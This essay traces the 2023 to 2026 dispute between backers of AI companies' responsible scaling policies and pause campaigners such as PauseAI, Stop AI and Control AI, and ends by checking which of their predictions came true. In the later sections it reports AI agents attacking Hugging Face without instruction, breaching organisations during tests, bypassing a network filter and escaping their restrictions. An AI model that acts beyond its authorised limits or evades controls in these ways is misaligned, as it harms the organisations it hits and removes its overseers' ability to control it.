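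Michaël Trazzi organised the marches in San Francisco through Stop the AI Race. He had interviewed Elmore in 2024 and pressed her on what governments could realistically do. The first march began at Anthropic's headquarters in March 2026 and went on to OpenAI and xAI. Futurism reported that Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Guido Reichstadter, who had previously held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, also marched. He co-founded Stop AI, whose founders Elmore had expelled from PauseAI for wanting to break the law, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The military theme of February 2024 also returned in 2026, when protesters outside OpenAI chanted against a "robot war", according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, though PauseAI does not seem to have organised that protest.

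By July the demand had become very precise. Robin Sloan (2026), who joined the march on 11 July, described it in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* as a call for the chief executive of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory "credibly does the same". He wrote that he came because he admired this demand, and that he would have stayed away from a general protest against AI.

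Like an RSP, the promise the marchers wanted was a conditional pause, but a company would stop when its rivals stopped, whatever its own tests showed. This addressed the problem in Wasil's example of two rival companies. A chief executive would also give up almost nothing by agreeing, because the promise would have no effect until everyone else had made it. For the same reason, winning the promise might change little. Any company could say that one rival's pause was not credible, and somebody would have to check Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had already accepted the idea of a joint, verified slowdown, so the marchers were asking for a firmer and more public version of a position the companies had begun to take.

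In September 2026, after Amodei and Altman called for government help in setting the pace of AI development, Stop the AI Race announced another march, from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi explained that the federal government had not responded, so the marchers would ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. A city probably doesn't have the power to do this, and most of the computers that train the models are elsewhere.

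## How did the dispute divide insiders from outsiders?

Most of the people who argued over scaling policies in 2023 feared the same thing and read the same websites, and many had worked for or taken money from the same few organisations. Insiders thought the best hope of slowing AI was people the companies would listen to, while outsiders thought such people would always ask for too little. Each side also believed the other was hurting its chances of success.

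### Hubinger's challenge

Evan Hubinger spent three years as a research fellow at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, where he helped draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP). In October 2023 he praised pause advocates for building public support, but complained that they had no clear use for that support. He argued that a government or company could act on a request for an RSP, but could do little with a bare demand for a pause. He warned that RSPs "could very much live or die right now based on public support".

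He hoped the policies would lead to law in stages. Companies would promise to stop scaling when their models gained certain abilities, and governments would then make the promises compulsory. He thought governments did this well once most of an industry had signed up and only a few firms were still pressing on. By the time a model might be able to seize control, researchers would ideally understand its inner workings well enough to tell whether it was deceiving them. If they did not, the rules would block further scaling until they did. Even someone who wanted a permanent stop could use this route by pressing for thresholds that no company could meet.

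Hubinger also reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what condition should end it, and should therefore ask for that condition in an RSP. This argument works for people whose condition is a test result, but it does little for those who objected that the company would judge the result, as Control AI and the Future of Life Institute did. Hubinger wanted governments to take over the judging eventually, but he had seen more progress with the companies and was happy to start with them.

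One commenter thought the demand for concreteness was itself dangerous, and compared it with neuroscience research on attention. Scientists there measure reaction times and brain waves while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, because they can measure those things. The commenter wrote that many privately admit they still have no idea what attention is. AI safety, the commenter worried, might similarly settle for the tests it had and forget how little they showed. Hubinger replied that developers could already test for dangerous abilities, and that he had openly left the tests of safety unspecified. He thought it unfair to criticise his plan for relying on an unsolved problem unless the critic had a plan that did not.

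The pause groups' plan was to stop AI development until somebody solved the safety problem. Hubinger considered that politically unrealistic, so much of the disagreement was about politics. His own plan has political weaknesses too. At the start of 2025, a fairly sympathetic reader saw no likely way to get reasonable policies from 80 per cent of companies in time, and thought RSPs might still work as international regulation but not as voluntary promises.

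### Does a small win use up the chance of a bigger one?

Hubinger thought a first round of RSPs would make later successes easier for safety advocates. He compared this to American presidents, citing research that they tend to gain influence in Congress when they win votes there.

Akash Wasil, who had co-written Control AI's paper with Andrea Miotti, expected the reverse. He argued that governments pay attention to a subject for a limited time, and that the British government was looking for something substantial to show its voters. If companies gave it a weak measure, the result could be worse than if everyone worried about AI had united behind a stronger one. A commenter on Hubinger's post added that the odds of a moratorium depended partly on what people said about it, so Anthropic and ARC made one less likely each time they called it unrealistic.

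The evidence does not settle this. The companies' 2023 policies led to the 2024 Seoul commitments, as Hubinger's theory predicts, but those were also voluntary. Nobody can know what governments would have done at Bletchley if the insiders had asked for a halt. Rishi Sunak had already said he would not rush to regulate, which suggests there was less to lose than Wasil feared. The comparison with presidents is also doubtful, because a president who wins one vote can choose the next fight, while an advocate who wins a promise from a company still needs the company's consent for the next one.

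Wasil also thought too much of the best talent had gone to RSPs and the companies, and too little to groups such as Conjecture and the Center for AI Policy, a Washington organisation that lobbied for binding rules. He admitted that both had important flaws, which he blamed partly on the shortage of talent. Holden Karnofsky later replied that only a handful of people had been working on RSPs when Wasil wrote. Model testing had attracted many more, but Karnofsky thought most of them would not otherwise have campaigned for an immediate pause.

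Neither man offered a count. The available figures show that advocacy was small, but not that RSPs had shrunk it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that fewer than 60 people worked full time on AI governance advocacy in the United States. PauseAI wrote in 2026 that it had operated in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 since 2023, and that its money would run out that October.

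Other things besides RSPs kept people away from campaigning. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* complained in April 2025 that LessWrong's users still neglected public outreach. In an earlier discussion, one participant had given a reason for this neglect, saying that young people who begin by persuading others are tempted to exaggerate or lie, and learn to think badly. Careers advice may also have mattered. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticised how 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, presented jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic to people who wanted to work on safety.

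The outsiders' suspicion about money has some support. An Open Philanthropy staff member said the organization had funded policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and by the writer Sam Hammond. The staff member liked more advocacy projects than Open Philanthropy would fund, because grants had to meet a higher bar and Open Philanthropy was sometimes the wrong funder. But the same person was excited about the Future of Life Institute's work in Europe, so the funder was not simply avoiding groups that had called for a pause.

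### Money, jobs and reputation

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, discussed the dispute in writing with a user called OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about six months and then moved to Washington. Their conversation, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, is the fullest account of the social pressures on both sides, but it is almost entirely testimony, and much of it doesn't name the people involved.

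Habryka said that people in Washington who feared extinction from AI were recruiting like-minded people into important policy jobs while asking them to keep quiet about how well they knew each other. He said he had heard this from many people there, and that the group punished those who talked openly. Outside Washington, a few people working on AI policy had asked OliviaJ to play down their friendship if it came up. She had also heard secondhand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned extinction.

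Many of these people belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. One of its largest donors had founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after a huge fraud. Habryka thought the public therefore had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. He feared that officials who discovered the network on their own would react with something like a McCarthyist purge. But he was afraid to publish an overview that named people, because he expected to make many enemies and had promised to keep too many secrets.

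In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka and OliviaJ also criticized Conjecture. Habryka reproduced an email he had sent to Eliezer Yudkowsky in April 2023, which said that Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour had tried hard to have LessWrong delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that public criticism made diplomacy with OpenAI more difficult. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different story from Conjecture, but still concluded that Conjecture did whatever seemed tactically useful. If Habryka's account is accurate, Alfour was protecting an insider strategy only months before he and Connor Leahy accused others of cowardice for doing the same. That would make him inconsistent, but it would not affect whether the accusation was right.

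Conjecture attracted funding despite its reputation. Habryka recalled that it had received millions of dollars from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk. OliviaJ said most people she knew in the community were aware of Conjecture's poor reputation, and she wished those with concerns had explained them to her before she took the job. She also understood its appeal, since it shared MIRI's pessimism but, unlike MIRI, offered individuals something to do.

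A commenter who had worked on Control AI's campaign defended it. The commenter had heard doubts about Conjecture's honesty before joining and had watched for signs of deception, but found Miotti careful to say only what he believed. The commenter thought people in Washington withheld information far more readily, and that people around San Francisco often kept quiet for fear of sounding stupid. Another commenter criticized Control AI's banner on X, which showed Dario Amodei saying there was a one in four chance that AI would cause human extinction. This was more than he had said.

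Some insiders worried that if campaigners used Amodei's risk estimate against RSPs, other executives would learn to be vague. A critic replied that people who run such risks with everyone's lives should state them whatever the consequences. The critic is right about that duty, but campaigners who want candour still have a reason to quote the estimate accurately. Amodei has continued to write at length about the dangers despite this treatment.

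The clearest test of buying influence came two weeks after the conversation. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky had taken a seat on OpenAI's board, which later passed to Helen Toner, a policy researcher. One participant in the comments described this as partly a trade in reputation that brought OpenAI recruits and an air of responsibility. On 17 November 2023 Toner and three other directors fired Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner lost her seat, so whatever the directors' reasons, the insiders lost their formal power over the leading AI company the first time they made serious use of it.

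### Did scaling policies cause the split?

The dispute began before the policies. Habryka said that for about five years, people working on AI governance had been the loudest in telling others to talk less about extinction and avoid the media. He said this consensus broke down after FTX's collapse, when the open letter and Yudkowsky's article appeared. A commenter thought ChatGPT was a better explanation for the change, because people could now see for themselves what the warnings were about. In both accounts, the break came before September 2023.

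Distrust of Anthropic also predated the dispute. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* records that when Habryka's organisation closed its shared offices for AI safety workers in March 2023, one of his reasons was that he felt "quite worried" about Anthropic's plan for alignment.

The open letter that month had also provoked a quarrel between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and people most concerned about future dangers, which *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described as an emerging conflict of identity. Critics of the letter such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were outsiders to the companies but did not want FLI's pause, so the outsiders were not united.

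The policies sharpened the dispute by giving people a document to support or oppose. OliviaJ counted three heated disputes in a few weeks, over RSPs, the essay on lying, and Nate Soares's conduct. She thought the critics had strong points in all three but had framed them as accusations of immorality, and that some were pursuing personal grudges.

In 2024 the backers of RSPs and the campaigners for a pause mostly took the same side again, this time over a specific bill, California's SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol and to be able to shut a model down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits if their failures led to a catastrophe. This was close to the second stage of Hubinger's plan, with a state government turning company policies into law. FLI and PauseAI supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and after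 the bill's author accepted many of them, Amodei told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The opposition came from companies that did not want to be regulated by a state, including OpenAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it in September.

### Sit-ins and blockades

The outsiders meanwhile divided over whether to break the law. PauseAI kept its protests legal. Two members it had expelled, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, founded Stop AI in 2024. The new group demanded a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds humans. That autumn, its members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police arrested several of them.

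People who expect everyone to die within a few years have an obvious argument for civil disobedience, since a night in a cell matters little by comparison. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made a practical argument against it, pointing out that climate protesters can appeal to a scientific consensus, which AI safety lacked. The critic thought someone blocking an office door and talking about extinction would look to a passer-by like a caricature of a prophet of doom. The critic aimed this at PauseAI, which did not organise such blockades. Stop AI could therefore damage PauseAI's reputation, even though PauseAI had expelled Stop AI's founders.

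Legal protest also embarrassed some insiders. In another exchange on the forum, a critic called PauseAI's protests "juvenile", citing a video in which the crowd chanted "Anthropic sucks" and called Demis Hassabis reckless. Others thought this was mild for a protest. One participant compared AI policy to professional football, where an amateur who wanders onto the pitch makes the whole team worse. A PauseAI supporter replied that the professionals had no strikers and that many of them were colluding with the other side.

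PauseAI has since described the different groups as parts of one movement. In its 2026 appeal for funds, it gave experts, policy organisations and radical activists separate jobs, with the radicals widening the range of opinions people consider acceptable. Its own job was to show politicians that voters cared. It cited its Brussels conference, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Readers soon noticed that the appeal covered only the international organisation. One objected that nobody could judge PauseAI without knowing what PauseAI US, which has separate leadership, had done, and a staff member promised a fuller account later.

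### Where the line runs in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The same month, 13 groups planned to march on the companies' San Francisco offices, with Soares among the expected speakers, although MIRI had decided two years earlier to leave protests to others. Control AI had moved the other way, from a truck in Parliament Square towards Parliament itself. By then more than 125 British lawmakers backed its campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a threat to national and global security, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

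In September, Amodei took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Two things had persuaded him: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

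Amodei still thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable answer to people who wanted a pause to allow time for alignment research. But FLI's letter had also asked for shared safety rules, which companies could have written without stronger models. He now argues that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing", which was also true in 2023.

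In 2023 a commenter suggested to Hubinger that companies publish two policies, one for acting alone and a stricter one to apply if their rivals joined in. Hubinger, who stressed that he was no lawyer, believed competition law ruled this out unless the White House made an exception. Amodei likewise wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's help.

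The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis welcomed the essay. Outsiders were less enthusiastic: Karpf (2026), for example, agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should police itself. He also noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Stop the AI Race responded with its march to San Francisco's City Hall.

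On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation based on the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They included risk assessments before training, independent tests with government power to block a model, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quoted his view that a pause remained "both infeasible and undesirable". He also said that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

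Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by a former OpenAI researcher, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the proposals a step in the right direction and wanted much more. He thought that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. The main positions at the end of 2026 were these:

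| Who | Should development stop? | Who should control the pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | No, but it should slow down | Companies at first, then governments with power to block unsafe models |
| Lifland | Yes, AI research should pause as soon as possible, and resume slowly if China refuses a deal | Governments, through an international agreement |
| Stop the AI Race | Yes, with each company promising to stop if the others do | The companies jointly and, since September, the city of San Francisco |
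| Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | Yes, for superintelligence, permanently | Congress, by law |

Insiders and outsiders now agree that companies should slow down before a catastrophe proves the need. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while Lifland wants many years. They also disagree about whether anyone can stay at the front of the AI race while restraining it.

Amodei believes a leading company can influence its rivals by example. He wrote that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually take an interest in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked this approach but thought Anthropic's standards were "woefully inadequate", so encouraging others to match them did little to make up for speeding up the race. He added that a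 company could set an example from second place.

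## Which of the campaigners' predictions came true?

Three of the campaigners' claims from 2023 were specific enough to check three years later, and so were two that Paul Christiano made in defence of scaling policies.

| Prediction | Who made it in 2023 | What would have counted against it | Outcome by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition will make companies weaken their promises | Wasil | A company keeping a costly promise while its rivals carried on | Largely true |
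| The policies will put no real limit on scaling | Leahy, Control AI | A company holding back a model because its policy required it | Mostly true, with one partial exception |
| The tests will prove inadequate | Miotti and Wasil | Tests that settled whether a model had crossed a threshold | True, though the effects varied |
| Scaling policies will make a pause more likely | Christiano | A company dropping its promise to pause when its protections fell behind | False for Anthropic's own promise, unproven otherwise |
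| Scaling policies will make regulation easier | Christiano | No laws, or laws that ignored the policies | True for rules on openness, not for rules on stopping |

### Would competition weaken the promises?

Wasil had expected a company to break its policy if a close rival looked likely to overtake it. Anthropic instead rewrote its policy before the old one would have forced it to stop. It had already been loosening the policy for some time.

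Anthropic lists the earlier changes in its changelog. In October 2024 it stopped treating self-copying as a trigger for ASL-3 protections, although its first policy had a more detailed test for this danger than for any other. A model that passed that test would now only prompt further tests and faster preparation. The company also dropped the sixfold safety buffer because it thought the science was too immature to predict how large a buffer should be. It allowed six months of improvements between tests instead of three. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 protections, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model's weights. The essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum that month.

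Competition does not explain all of Anthropic's changes to its policy. The company gave technical reasons for them, and some made the policy stricter. In October 2024, for example, it added a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and began to require a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the main promise of the 2023 version, which was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic could not keep up with the safety procedures for the next level. The new version sets out steps the whole industry should take at each level of danger, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It lists its own plans separately and calls most of them public goals, not hard commitments. It also promises to report on the risks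 of its models every three to six months, with outside reviewers for the most capable ones.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It will wait if it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will also wait if it has not yet contained the risk of catastrophe but there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have.

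Wasil's example shows how little the new policy requires. Company A has a highly capable model and needs two years to learn to control it, while Company B is careless and two months behind. Company A has no clear lead and cannot say that its rivals are careful, so the policy does not require it to wait. If Company B were much further behind, Company A would have to wait, but only while it believed it had a significant lead.

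Anthropic's second policy had already come closer to the loose exception that Wasil wrongly attributed to the first. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, the second policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another leading developer was about to put the world at serious risk by passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic gave competition as a reason for the rewrite. It argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research, though it admitted that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also told Business Insider that competition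 had increased and regulation was lacking.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite after joining Anthropic full time in January 2025, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that his main reason was instead to correct design flaws. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. People generally took those thresholds to require protecting the weights from state-backed thieves, and he saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, potentially for years. Declaring a model dangerous would have triggered such a pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models were not dangerous. He wanted to remove that pressure, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgements.

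Competition still lies behind this reason. Karnofsky accepted that a long slowdown might be a good idea if the rest of the industry joined in, but he thought some companies not far behind would see it as an opportunity. So Wasil was right about the competitive pressure, but he had expected a company to break its rule, whereas Anthropic changed the rule in advance and announced the change.

People disagreed about whether that amounted to breaking a promise. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But Oliver Habryka, replying to the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus's crew bound him. Karnofsky agreed that it had been easy to get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Outsiders had understood it that way too. Sarah Myers West of the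 AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, described it as a pledge to stop building Anthropic's tools if the company could not keep them safe. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

The campaigners who commented mostly felt vindicated. FLI's Max Tegmark summarised Anthropic's attitude as a request for trust in 2024 and "Nvm" ("never mind") in 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote that, as far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to do something safe and expensive in the future had backed out when the time came. His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind so that it could join Google with an ethics board. Mowshowitz's long collection of reactions has none from Control AI or PauseAI. PauseAI marched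 in London four days after the rewrite, but the marchers were asking chief executives for new promises.

The original backers had mixed feelings. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually with no single moment to raise the alarm. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thought the new version was better but described something like grief for the spirit of the first one. He admitted that he and colleagues had made the early commitments sound firmer than they were.

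Yudkowsky had also called the policy "empty", but the evidence is against him on that point. Anthropic kept its promise to apply ASL-3 protections in 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that its models were safe without them. Karnofsky believes that without this promise the company would not have built such strong filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He was judging his own work, but his account is detailed and frank about what had gone badly. However, the promises Anthropic kept were ones it could meet without too great a sacrifice.

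When FLI's reviewers graded OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in 2026, they found that Anthropic was not the only company to retreat. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the new text.

### Did the policies limit scaling?

Leahy had told the *Guardian* that "the actual policy is nothing", and Control AI's truck had carried the words "No limits". These claims would have been wrong if a company had held back a model because its own policy required it to. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had thought there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and Mowshowitz reported that it stood at about zero after the rewrite. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any leading company would, on its own, slow down significantly because of such a policy, which is close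 to what Control AI had been saying.

Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What prompted the decision | Did a scaling policy play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its GPT-6 Astra model that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "critical" level of danger | Yes |
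| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | An attack on Hugging Face by its AI agents in July | Apparently not |
| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Probably its models' breaches of three organisations during faulty tests | Apparently not |
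| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Agents escaping their restrictions | Apparently not |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Unclear |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | Announced with Amodei's proposals for slower development | No known threshold |

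OpenAI's decision on 7 August 2026 to halt some internal work is the best evidence against the campaigners. Reuters linked the halt to the company's warning about its next model in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity, as defined in the company's Preparedness Framework. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

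Both sides can cite this episode as evidence for their view. A backer of scaling policies would say that OpenAI recognised a danger, built protections and then released the model, as the policies are meant to work. A campaigner would reply that OpenAI put a model in its most dangerous category and began selling it within the week, on its own judgement that the protections were good enough. Both accounts are factually correct, but they differ over whether a policy that ends in release after less than a month counts as a limit.

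The other August halts followed accidents. OpenAI's two-week halt came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking ability. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) covered the halt, and the planned rewrite suggests that the existing rules had not dealt with such a case. Anthropic announced its halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

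Reports differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an agent that got round a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (September 2026) linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI paused only after something had gone wrong. The company said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. An RSP would have imposed much the same condition and would also have let the company decide when it had met it.

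OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The *Wall Street Journal* reported it, according to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. A test stopped this release, as backers of evaluations had hoped would happen. But the report did not link the decision to a threshold in the framework, and OpenAI had paused its most capable models only days before. A company in that position has ordinary commercial reasons not to release a model that ignores its instructions.

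These pauses are also a weak test of Wasil's argument that no company could risk stopping in a race. In his example, Company A needed two years and was two months ahead. A two-week pause would leave it six weeks ahead, and even a six-week delay would leave it slightly ahead. After the February rewrite, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost. A six-week delay to one model probably does not meet that condition.

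### Did the tests prove inadequate?

Wasil wrote in his 2023 article that the plan relied on "tests that do not exist", and thought it very likely that AI's abilities would keep growing faster than anyone's ability to detect the dangers. By 2026 the tests existed, but some were no longer adequate for the strongest models.

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. METR could not say how far above 16 hours the true figure was, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above that length were unreliable with its existing tasks. The test measures general ability, not a particular danger, but several of the dangers in the scaling policies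 require a model that can work alone for long periods.

Anthropic had expected its thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but when it announced the new policy, it wrote that they were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that they pose little risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions about biology is easier than making a pathogen in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

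Miotti and Wasil were therefore right that the tests could not do what the policies required of them. They were only partly right about the consequences. They had warned that a company would keep scaling until it had clear evidence that a model was dangerous, but in May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter protections without such evidence. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

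At the higher thresholds, uncertainty became a reason not to stop. Anthropic could be cautious about ASL-3 without a long pause, but the same caution about the next tests would have required one. MIRI's Barnett and Thiergart had predicted in 2024 that when a test triggered, people would have strong reasons to call the science too immature to justify stopping. Anthropic's leaders did cite the immaturity of the science, among other reasons, when they removed the commitment to stop, though they did so before the higher thresholds had triggered.

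The ambiguity also damaged the backers' plan for getting governments to act. METR had imagined that a developer forced to continue by reckless rivals would announce that its own scaling was no longer safe, and that governments would respond. Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, now thought this had been a mistake. He saw no line that companies would cross early enough to prevent disaster but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. He expected a company that stopped during the long uncertain period between those points to look as if it were raising a false alarm.

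### Did the backers' own predictions hold up?

In October 2023 Christiano predicted that policies like Anthropic's would make a pause more likely if a company could not put its protections in place quickly enough. By early 2026 Karnofsky had concluded that Anthropic could not protect its weights from state-backed thieves in time. Under the old policy this should have led to a pause once its models crossed the next threshold, but the company removed the requirement. Christiano had expected that level of security to be extremely difficult to achieve, but he had not suggested that a company might respond by withdrawing its promise. Karnofsky said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs, which is consistent with METR's 2023 text but not with Hubinger's promotion of them as "pauses done right".

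Support for a slowdown did grow in 2026, among company employees and even chief executives, and scaling policies may have contributed. AI's growing role in building its successors, for which Anthropic had written a threshold in 2024, helped persuade Amodei, but so did the attack on Hugging Face. It is impossible to tell how much support there would have been without the policies.

Christiano had a better record on regulation. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union now require or encourage leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and that these plans resemble RSPs. Wasil had feared that voluntary promises would distract governments from passing any laws, but that did not happen in those places.

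However, the laws did not include the most important promise. Karnofsky wrote that governments had not come close to requiring ambitious protections or pauses in particular circumstances. Drake Thomas accepted that the attempt to turn "if a model can do this, we must do that" into law had failed, partly because political opinion had changed and partly because exact thresholds were hard to set years ahead. He saw some benefit in finding this out through voluntary policies before governments had written bad thresholds into law.

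Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to grade the companies' policies in 2023, thought the promises had done harm. He said Anthropic had used them to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas replied that the aim had been to get the commitments into law. The events fit both accounts, since Anthropic did ask governments to build on its policy, and governments adopted the parts that burdened the companies least.

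By September 2026 there was also a sign that a prediction that is harder to measure had come true. Leahy and Alfour argued in 2023 that politicians would take a halt seriously if people inside the AI companies said what they feared. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could destroy humanity, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Fortune (2026), he pointed out that even AI developers concede it might endanger humanity. Sanders already wanted stricter rules, so he may have needed little persuading.
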